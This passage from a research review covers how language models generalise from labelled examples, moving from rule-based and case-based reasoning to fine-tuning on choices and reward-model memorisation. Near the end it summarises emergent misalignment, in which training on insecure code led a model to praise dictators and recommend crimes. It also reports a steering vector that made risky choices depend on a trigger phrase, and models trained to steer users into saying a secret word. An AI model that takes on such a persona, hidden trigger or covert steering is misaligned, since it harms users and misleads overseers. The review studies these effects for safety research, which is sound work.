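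Training the model to write out each step of column addition changed which of the withheld problems it failed. The model could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that appeared only in withheld problems. It could recombine steps it had seen but could not produce a new one. Since people also memorise single-digit sums, Hu and colleagues call reasoning rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonably sized training set can easily cover. By this definition, rule-based and case-based reasoning differ partly in how large the memorised pieces are.

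The experiments also qualify the evidence from grokking. Hu and colleagues removed part of the data in a modular-addition setup where networks usually generalise long after memorising. Test accuracy rose late in training but stayed far below training accuracy. A network can therefore show delayed generalisation and still depend on training cases near the test case.

The models could compute longer sums when trained to follow an explicit rule. Hu and colleagues put a short program for column addition in the input and trained models to quote and apply it line by line. Llama-2-7B, trained this way on sums of up to five digits, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% with worked steps but no stated rule. GPT-3.5 reached over 95% on 12-digit sums after only 100 training examples. Most remaining errors were in basic operations, such as dropping two digits from a list instead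 of one.

Weights produced rule-based behaviour for Chan and colleagues but case-based behaviour here. One plausible reason is that the small transformers only had to ignore a feature, which requires only a straight boundary between the two classes, while addition requires a calculation on both inputs. The privacy rule combines two features, but a straight boundary can still separate good replies from bad ones. If a reply scores +1 for sharing a private fact and −1 for consent, it is bad when the total is above 0.5. That makes the rule closer to the small transformers' task than to addition, though neither experiment tested a rule of this kind.

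### Made-up words and newer models

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 open models, including some from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which are newer than GPT-2 and Llama-2. In their task, copying the nearest example and applying the rule give different answers. One prompt defines four endings: "il" for small, "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. The model then sees made-up words for one small thing, many small things and one big thing (zud-or-um), and must give the word for many big wugs, a kind not in the examples. Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings of zud-or-um gives wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

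Of the total probability assigned to these two answers, six models gave at least 70% to the copied one, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions, so the trend with size that Chan and colleagues found within one family of models doesn't hold across families. The copying models had been given the rule but failed to use it, and putting many labelled cases in a prompt would not obviously fix that.

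To find out what controlled the answer, the researchers stopped the model from attending to particular words. In Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the nearest example had about twice the effect of blocking the requested value ("many"). In models that applied the definitions, blocking the requested value had several times more effect than blocking the ending. The researchers then followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested value replaced the nearest example as the main influence on the answer, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. The model could write the correct form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. So a model may start to rely on the right information long before its answers improve.

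Training on documents that define endings and then include questions about them produced this change. Further training on text that contained definitions did not, and neither did a penalty on attention to the copied ending. The benefit was narrow, since exercises built from real documents taught a model to follow new meanings for labels but did not change its behaviour on the made-up words. If the same holds for values, labels will teach a model to apply a principle only if the training cases require it to, and the skill may not carry over to a different kind of principle.

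Copying can also mislead a model when all the examples have the same answer. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that OLMo3-7B tended to repeat the pattern of answers in the prompt, and that its accuracy on letter counting stayed near zero throughout pretraining. OLMo3-32B did the actual task more often, but could suddenly lose this ability as training went on. A prompt in which every case happens to be labelled "acceptable" has the same structure.

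Other recent studies find that language models do abstract, though not always in the way people do. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on the rules of invented languages. A search of eight training corpora for 19 strings from the tasks found only one, in unrelated text, so the models probably did not succeed by recalling memorised answers. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people used the relation between active and passive sentences to extend a pattern from its form alone. The language models did worse on passive sentences and made such generalisations only where an analogy in meaning was available.

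There is also evidence that examples in a prompt activate a rule-following mechanism the model already has. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced such a mechanism in three model families and found that it already worked before accuracy was high. Copying internal activity from prompts with examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Labelled cases in a prompt may therefore work best when they point to a rule the model can already apply.

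### A learning curve that stored cases can reproduce

Some claims about abstraction rest on the order in which a model learns. Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning tracked which words GPT-2 small predicted after different verbs as it trained. Its predictions after verbs of transfer, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ from those after verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs of the same class. A simple model that only counted words showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction comes first in GPT-2.

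Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, produced the same order with learners that have no abstractions at all. Their learner keeps a separate tally for each of 71 verbs, and what it observes about one verb never affects another. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of the next word as

P(word | verb) = (count of that word after that verb + k) / (n + kV)

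V is the vocabulary size, here 1,000 words, and k controls how strongly the starting assumption that all words are equally likely affects the learner's estimates. A single observation raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 9.2% when k = 0.01, but only to 0.2% when k = 1.

| k | Classes separate first | Individual verbs separate first | Tie or not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
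| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

In an idealised version with no sampling noise, classes separated before individual verbs in 85% of runs. This happened because of how Jian and Manning defined separation. They counted classes as separate once enough verbs were reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances, but counted individual verbs as separate only when the average distance between them passed a fixed threshold. A learner that changes its estimates slowly will usually meet the standard for classes first.

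So this learning curve is no longer evidence that GPT-2 forms abstractions first, although Houghton and Kapatsinski point out that GPT-2 may still do so. The result does not weaken the tests that withhold a combination, because a learner with a separate tally for each verb could not predict anything about a new verb or work out wug-or-nak. It also does not weaken the earlier finding by Wurgaft and colleagues that transformers generalise before they memorise, because their evidence came from predictions for urns the models had never seen.

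Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction between rules and stored cases is well defined for neural networks. Part of what a network learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell", so its knowledge of the verb includes knowledge of the verb's class. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* examines six models that make predictions from tables of data. It finds that models with similar accuracy can generalise in quite different ways, and that behaviour commonly shifts from case-based in early layers to more rule-based in deeper ones, so a single model can mix the two. For value labels, checking which withheld cases a model gets right is probably more useful than sorting models into two types.

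### The number game and the size principle

The experiments so far have few candidate rules. In the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, there are many. A player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept, such as 2 and 8, and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis h after the examples X:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′), with the sum over every hypothesis h′.

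The hypotheses include mathematical rules, such as "even numbers", and intervals, such as "20 to 30", which stand for similarity. If the examples are random draws from the concept, each of the |h| numbers in it is equally likely to come up, so for n examples that all belong to h,

P(X | h) = (1 / |h|)^n

Under the size principle, smaller hypotheses gain probability over larger ones that also fit the examples. Between 2 and 100 there are six powers of two and fifty even numbers, so the examples 2 and 8 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)², or about 69 to 1. One example would favour it by only 8 to 1, and three by 579 to 1. The player then averages over the hypotheses. If these two were the only candidates and equally likely at the start, the probability that 10 belongs to the concept would be 11% after the example 8 and 1.4% after both examples.

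The size principle applies to examples that someone chose because they belong to the concept. With instance labels, the developer often picks the cases and the labeller only judges them. If a developer asks whether 2 and 8 belong, both hypotheses predict "yes" with certainty, so the answers don't change the odds between them. Separating them would take a label on a number like 10. Example answers that experts wrote can thus support a narrow rule in a way that "acceptable" verdicts on other people's answers can't.

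Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared existing data from people with the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of one to four example numbers. For each set, they asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged ten runs. They also fitted the Bayesian model's rule bias, which is the prior weight it gives to mathematical rules rather than intervals. The best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. Given 10 and 3, people favoured nearby numbers, and their confidence fell gradually with distance. This pattern was much weaker in o1-mini.

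With a single example, o1-mini barely generalised. Shown 15, it mostly accepted only 15, much like a look-up table, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and other multiples of five. Bazigaran and Sohn attribute this to maximum-likelihood inference, which picks the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable, regardless of how plausible that hypothesis was beforehand. "Only 15" gives the example a probability of 1, while "multiples of five" gives it 1/20. With four examples, o1-mini matched the baseline Bayesian model about as well as people did. Because o1-mini needed more examples than people to find these concepts, they count as more complex for it under prequential coding.

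The fitted values need some caution, because the model that gave o1-mini a rule bias of 1 describes it poorly. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best-fitting Bayesian model scored 0.49 for o1-mini, compared with 0.30 for people. The maximum-likelihood version fit o1-mini better, at 0.42. People's answers matched the model slightly better without the size principle (0.33 against 0.36), which suggests that they didn't treat the examples strictly as random draws. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four language models are now several generations old.

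### Right answers without a stated rule

If a model infers a rule from examples and then applies it, it should be able to state the rule about as often as it answers correctly. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rules for transforming lists of numbers. One rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Given five examples of a rule for three-number lists, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and transformed a new list correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 on five-number lists, the figures were 22% and 65%. Models also tended to need fewer examples to answer a new case correctly than to state the rule.

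The gap doesn't show that the models lacked the rule, because a network may apply a rule it can't put into words, just as people in the moral-judgement experiments judged by principles they couldn't state. The evidence from neighbouring examples is stronger. Li and colleagues varied how close the examples were to the test list, measuring closeness number by number. On five-number lists, GPT-4o scored 66% with randomly chosen examples, 84% when all five were close to the test list, and 49% when none of them matched it closely in any position. When GPT-4o solved a test case with close examples, it usually solved other cases nearby too, but only about half of those across the whole range.

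Still, 49% is a high score for a model without close examples. The task requires every number in the output to be right, which copying a distant example's output would rarely achieve. GPT-4o seems to have worked out at least some of the transformations and used close examples to do better. If the same holds for values, a few labelled cases in a prompt would make a model more reliable on similar cases than on unusual ones, where its judgement may matter most.

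### Preferences inferred from a conversation

A system can also turn what it learns about a user into written rules. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method in which a language model looks at sample requests, asks the user about preferences that would affect the choice, and writes a short list of rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." The model asks again if its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and accepts a revised rule only if the revision does no worse on earlier decisions.

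The researchers tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each task had several reasonable options, and the user preferred one of them. The table gives the average percentage of choices that matched the user's preference.

| What the model had to go on | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR's rules | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |
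| Transcript of a similar conversation | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| Examples with the preferred choice marked | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| Rules summarised from marked examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| The request alone | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

Writing rules down doesn't by itself explain CLIPR's advantage, because rules summarised from marked examples did no better overall than the examples themselves. In the fetching task, neither helped much, probably because the user had a separate ranking for each of ten categories of object. Knowing that someone prefers Coke to Pepsi doesn't help predict whether they prefer apples to oranges, and a question can cover a whole ranking that a few examples would miss. CLIPR also received feedback on its decisions along the way, which makes it harder to compare fairly with the transcript.

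The rules carried over between models, often with little loss of accuracy, so they contained information about the user and weren't just prompts that suited one model. But the simulated user answered from a fixed profile, which guaranteed that there were coherent preferences to find. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time in familiar kinds of situation, compared with 69.5% for the transcript method. In unfamiliar situations the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, which was not a significant difference. Nearly all participants agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

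Outside such interviews, users often reveal their preferences indirectly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle this, using 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences. Some users state a preference outright, some mention it in passing, some hint at it through tone or metaphor, and some reveal it only through their reactions to experiences over several conversations. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for advice to which the preference was relevant, and another model graded the answers. Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit. The drop was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because the other models made little use of preferences even when users stated them.

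The test format also affected the models' scores. They scored much better on multiple-choice questions, but Guo and colleagues suspect that some of this came from a shortcut. The three wrong options may all include the same thing the user dislikes, so a model could find the right answer by picking the option without it, even with no information about the user. When the models judged one option at a time, which removes this clue, their scores were closer to chance.

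Some questions required the model to apply the reason behind a preference to a new topic. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on these questions than on those about the original preferences. Adding a sentence that reminded them to consider the user's past preferences helped. With it, the five models outside the GPT-5 series scored higher on the new topics than they had on the original preferences without it. Those models could often make the connection but tended not to without the reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but they still scored lower on the new topics than they had on the original preferences without the reminder.

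## What language models infer when fine-tuned on individual choices

In the list-transformation tests, models had the examples in the prompt while they tried to state the rule. Fine-tuning allows a stricter test. Researchers invent a rule, fine-tune a model on examples generated from it without stating the rule, and then ask about the rule in a new prompt that contains none of the examples. A learner that only compares new cases with stored ones would have no way to answer, so a correct answer is evidence that the model extracted something general.

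### A city known only by its distances

The method comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about "City 50337", each giving its distance or direction from a known city. The city was Paris, which no single statement revealed. The researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres and added noise to the distances. When they asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there, the models consistently did better than a baseline. In other tasks, models trained only on pairs of numbers (x, f(x)) could write a definition of the function and compute its inverse, and models trained only on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

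A model may correctly define a function as x + 14 simply because functions of that kind are common. Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on 19 functions with meaningless names, then compared how often it answered "x + 14" for the right name with a baseline of how often it gave that answer for the other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. The models beat the baselines on all five tasks but were not reliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and GPT-4 did better wherever the researchers tested both.

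A model might also memorise the distances and work out the city only when someone asks. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on three. If a model can't infer the city from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to infer it from memorised examples just before answering, so the fine-tuned models probably made the inference during training.

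Even when the models knew the answer, they could not always use it. Their distance estimates for cities more than 2,000 kilometres away were off by 283 kilometres on average, but they did worse on nearer cities, probably because they had never been trained on such short distances.

### Self-described attitudes to risk

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to preferences. They had GPT-4o write 500 questions that offered a choice such as $50 for certain or $100 with 50% probability, without words like "risk", "safe" or "chance". They labelled the riskier option as correct throughout one dataset and flipped every label in a second dataset of the same questions, so any difference between models trained on the two could come only from the labels.

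When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the version trained on the risky choices answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The version trained on the cautious choices always answered "cautious". Without this training, GPT-4o mostly answered "balanced" or "cautious". The two trained models also differed in the expected direction on seven longer evaluations, including ratings from 0 to 100. One indirect evaluation used a prompt stating that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, followed by a question about what photosynthesis is. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Betley and colleagues also trained models on long dialogues in which the assistant steered the user into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. These models could report the word and the goal.

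The 500 labels fit "I like risk" and "people like risk" equally well. When asked about "my friend Lucy", the model trained on risky choices tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. Betley and colleagues then added questions about six other people to the training data, with the answers GPT-4o would normally give. This removed almost all of the spillover, even for people who didn't appear in the new data. A few cases on which the two hypotheses disagreed were enough, just as a label on a short leak would settle the choice between the privacy rule and the length shortcut.

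### One hundred agents with random weights

Risk-seeking is a familiar trait with a name, so the models only had to recognise it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that no text could have described in advance. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each agent had five weights drawn at random from −100 to 100. The agent chose the option with the higher score,

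U = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that different attributes are comparable, and ωᵢ is the weight. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80, floor area −60 and everything else 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a condo with a height of 0.9 and an area of 0.7 scores 72 − 42 = 30. One with a height of 0.5 and an area of 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34, so he takes the small condo with the lower ceiling.

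Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights themselves. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and used logistic regression to estimate the learned weights, meaning those that best explained the new choices. In separate prompts, they asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. They averaged ten such answers to get the reported weights.

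| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with the agents' true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the model before any fine-tuning, with learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported with learned weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row controls for common sense. If the trained models had only guessed that people like high ceilings, the original models could have made the same guess, but their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made a choice and reported weights in the same prompt.

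The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights (a correlation of 0.54), while the true weights account for about 71%. The models acted on the preferences much more accurately than they described them. Part of the gap may come from measurement error, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, but the same error affects both correlations.

To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, this time to answer the question about weights with the true weights of 50 agents. They tested the models on the other 50 agents, then swapped the two halves. The models had never seen the tested agents' weights, so the rise to 0.74 and 0.75 came from better use of what they had already learned from the choices. Reports also improved for 100 new agents on which the models had not been fine-tuned. The models made choices for these agents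 based on what they already associated with them, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The accuracy of those reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. In studies of people reporting their own weights, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found is about 0.80.

The reports are stronger evidence of a learned rule than the choices are, because a model could make many of the same choices by comparing each new pair of condos with the 50 stored pairs.

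All the agents used the same form of rule, a weighted sum. There is separate evidence that fine-tuning can teach a general decision procedure. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In many situations, the models also did this in subject areas and framings that the training data didn't cover.

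### Why acting on a rule and stating it come apart

Training on choices rewards only the correct choice, so a model can bring its loss close to the minimum through any internal process that outputs the correct "A" or "B". The objective doesn't require the model to be able to answer questions about the weights it uses to choose.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose networks they could inspect. Qwen3 models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The reports of two mid-sized models were somewhat negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

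The large model also learned to act on the weights before it could report them accurately. With better training settings, its choices after 1,000 steps correlated with the true weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the training data contained no reports. Someone who had asked the model about its weights at step 1,000 could easily have concluded that it hadn't learned the rule.

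The likely explanation is where the network stores the preferences. A transformer processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's changes from a 64-layer network layer by layer and found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They suggest that a pretrained model already has mechanisms for putting what it represents into words, and that these can use only information that reaches them early enough. Preferences stored in later layers can still affect the choice.

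They tested this on a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when all its layers were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the preferences into the early part of the network, its reports became much more accurate.

Further evidence came from 32 pairs of adapters. The two adapters in a pair learned the same agent's preferences and chose equally well, but only one reported them accurately. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the others, it mattered most for reporting, while choosing depended most on layer 49. So the inaccurate reports came largely from a part of the network that contributed little to the choices. The measure of overlap between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, but it did not separate every adapter. A Gemma model with 31 billion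 parameters also stored its preferences early and reported them accurately, but without the long delay.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such reports introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave open the possibility that training on choices also taught the models to make matching statements without introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own internal states as such, and that current evidence doesn't establish this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the reports in the same experiments as partly introspective. This dispute doesn't affect whether the model has extracted a rule. The weights were random and weren't stated in the training data, so a model that reports them with some accuracy must have learned them from the choices.

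### Survey answers from one group or the other

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used real opinions instead of random weights, which have a known rule but don't resemble anybody's values. They selected American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ: 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide people by education and 104 that divide them by religion. They set some of these questions aside and reworded each of the others in 25 ways for training. A share p of the labels followed the first group's most common answer, and the rest followed the second group's. They trained models with p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using five sequences of training methods.

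They then counted how many of a model's answers matched each group:

agreement = (matches with group 1) / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mixture, so a corpus with 70% Democratic answers produced agreement above 0.7. On uncovered questions, agreement moved in the same direction but by less. It changed mainly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 and then levelled off. The table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's agreement was from 50%, in percentage points, averaged over mixtures and training sequences. A model that reproduced each mixture exactly would average 27.3.

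| Groups divided by | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 35.5 | 18.8 |
| Education | 37.3 | 9.2 |
| Religion | 36.1 | 19.7 |

The figures for uncovered questions call for some caution. The measure counts deviations in either direction, so chance alone would produce a number above zero. The agreement score also leaves out answers that matched neither group, which made up about 8% to 19% of answers to uncovered questions.

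The models clearly learned more than a list of answers. They may have inferred who was answering. A model that infers the answers come from a Democrat could use what it learned about Democrats in pretraining to answer new questions. Models can sometimes make this kind of inference. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots. When shown replies from the chatbot that always answers in German, GPT-4o could name it, though it struggled with two others.

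The shape of the curve gives this explanation only partial support. Suppose a model treats all the labels as coming from one Democrat or one Republican, with 30% of them errors. After 100 labels, 70 of them Democratic, the odds in favour of the Democrat are (0.7/0.3)^40, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1. More lopsided mixtures could hardly make the model more certain, which fits the levelling off. But the training sets were much larger than 100 labels, so such a model should also be nearly certain when 60% of the labels are Democratic. Agreement should therefore jump near p = 0.5, whereas Liu and colleagues observed a gradual shift.

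The effect could also arise without the model inferring an identity, because surveys often ask several questions about one subject. A model that learns the Democratic answer to one question about gun laws will tend to give a similar answer to another, either by comparing the two questions or by adopting an attitude to guns. This would also make the effect weaker on questions not covered in training, since some of them don't resemble any training question. Party may produce a larger shift than education because opinions on different subjects align more closely by party than by education, but a model that inferred identities would show the same difference. A better test would withhold whole subjects, for example by training on answers about the economy and testing on questions about religion and family. Asking the trained models which party they support would also help.

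The meaning of the answers can't easily explain some of the spread. Liu and colleagues had models with strong group preferences answer 5,000 questions from standard tests of reasoning, knowledge or mathematics, none of them survey questions, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models' preferences moved toward those of their teacher's group, including on survey questions the teacher had never seen. Nobody could tell a person's political party from their solutions to arithmetic problems, so the answers must have carried the preference in some less obvious way.

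The effect of a set of labels also depended on what the model had learned before, so two models trained on the same final set can end up with different values. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced corpus removed an existing preference for one party. But direct preference optimisation on a balanced corpus changed models little, and correcting a strong preference took a clear majority of labels favouring the other party.

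### Selecting a trait the model already had

Fine-tuning may produce such broad changes because it does something very simple inside the network. In Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the researchers repeated the risk experiment and some of the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter on a single layer and examined what it added to the network's activity. On the last 20 tokens of a training question and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, the additions almost all lay along the same line. The adapter was doing roughly

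h′ = h + v

where h is the layer's normal output, a long list of numbers, and v is a fixed list of the same length, called a steering vector. The researchers then discarded the adapter and trained a vector directly. For risk, the vector did at least as well as the adapter, both on the choices and on the questions about the model's own attitude. When they compared the vector taken from a cautious adapter with the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

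A fixed vector can only push the network's activity in one direction, so it cannot add a new procedure. The push has an effect because later layers already respond to that direction. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the base model already represents the trait, that many of its circuits use that representation, and that training makes it more active. The model then makes risky choices and also describes itself as bold, because both depend on the same representation. This would also explain the spillover to Lucy, since a constant push toward risk would affect answers about everyone.

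Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found similar results with the smallest possible adapter on a single layer. It produced accurate self-descriptions 100% of the time for risk and 85% for a model trained to write insecure code, about the same as a full adapter. It did somewhat worse than the full adapter on the secret-word game, scoring 66% against 72% for one word and 56% against 68% for another. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing one from the other made little difference, so the study found no sign that training had switched on a general "describe yourself" feature.

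If training selects traits the model already has, that would help explain how pretraining can make both rules and shortcuts quick to learn. But those traits may not include the exact rule the labellers followed.

The evidence for this account is strongest for simple traits. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that added vectors gave most of the benefit of full training on mathematics problems, but its claim that a vector can only amplify existing features is a working assumption. For functions, Wang and colleagues expected the learned vector to resemble the difference between a function's real name and its meaningless one. It didn't, and repeated runs produced quite different vectors. They also had to restrict the vector to places where the meaningless name appeared. A fixed vector can also have effects that depend on the prompt. One made the model choose risky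 options only when a trigger phrase was present, apparently because the vector changed what the model attended to.

The attribute-weight experiments are the hardest to explain as the selection of a single trait. They use 500 random weights, five for each of 100 agents, and the model has to apply Macbeth's weights to choices about condos without letting them affect Thor's choices about refrigerators. The model presumably already understood the individual preferences, such as wanting a high ceiling, but it had to learn from the labels how each agent combined and weighted them. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a new rule as well as select an existing trait, at least when the rule is a weighted sum of familiar attributes.

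When an existing trait fits the labels, though, it may be much broader than the trainers intended. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes the best-known case, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The same code mostly didn't have this effect when presented as material for a security course, so the model seems to have treated the examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found a small set of directions that distinguished reckless from careful speakers before any harmful training. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised such answers to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also stopped the model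 from learning the narrow behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, had some success in separating the narrow behaviour from the broad one. They found that the rate of unsafe medical advice after training predicts the rate of unsafe advice on home repairs, and that training only the last three layers weakens this link. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could induce or largely reverse the broad misbehaviour by adjusting individual features, such as ones for sarcasm or deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, which would mean that part of the spread comes from this damage rather than from inference.

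## What reward models keep from human preference labels

Researchers who invent a rule and generate labels from it can compare what a model learned with that rule. They can't do this with human preference labels, because nobody knows what rule produced them, or whether one did. They can still find out which labels a reward model gets right without having seen them, and which it gets right only after training on them. Verhoeven and colleagues did this for two large collections of human preferences.

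### Counterfactual memorisation

Their measure applies Feldman's test for memorised labels to preference pairs. It compares training runs that included a pair with runs that left it out:

counterfactual memorisation = (average probability of the right choice when the pair was in training) − (the same average when it was not)

If models trained on a pair give the preferred answer an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.3, the pair's score is the difference, 0.6. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.05, because the models do almost as well without training on it. A pair that the models get wrong either way also scores close to zero, so Verhoeven and colleagues look at both averages as well as the difference.

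One of their datasets, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from about 1,400 people, who rated answers by 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The other, Community Alignment, has about 137,000 pairs from people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers from the same model. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was left out of five. All of one person's pairs stayed together, so no model trained on anyone whose held-out choices it had to predict.

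The models were trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, even though held-out accuracy fell after the first pass, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Random guessing would get 50%. Most pairs needed little memorising, since the models usually got them right whether or not they had trained on them.

To see what set the other pairs apart, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of every answer, including length, politeness and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from the differences between the two answers and from what the datasets recorded about the people and the models. The network explained 39% of the variation in the scores for PRISM and about a third for Community Alignment.

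### Which pairs the models memorised

Reward models memorised most where people strongly preferred one answer. The models did better on pairs with stronger preferences, but the strength of the preference made much less difference on held-out pairs than on pairs in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, because a good reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise the difficult ones. They suggest that the models reduce their training loss by widening the score gap on pairs they already get right.

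Part of this result follows from the design of the PRISM experiment, where the training loss included the strength of each preference. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength and the researchers had to estimate it from the choices of different people who saw the same prompt. These pairs were easy for the people who labelled them, but may not have been easy for the models. On held-out PRISM pairs, the models predicted strong preferences hardly better than weak ones, except at the extremes. The models had often not learned to recognise what made one answer clearly better to the person.

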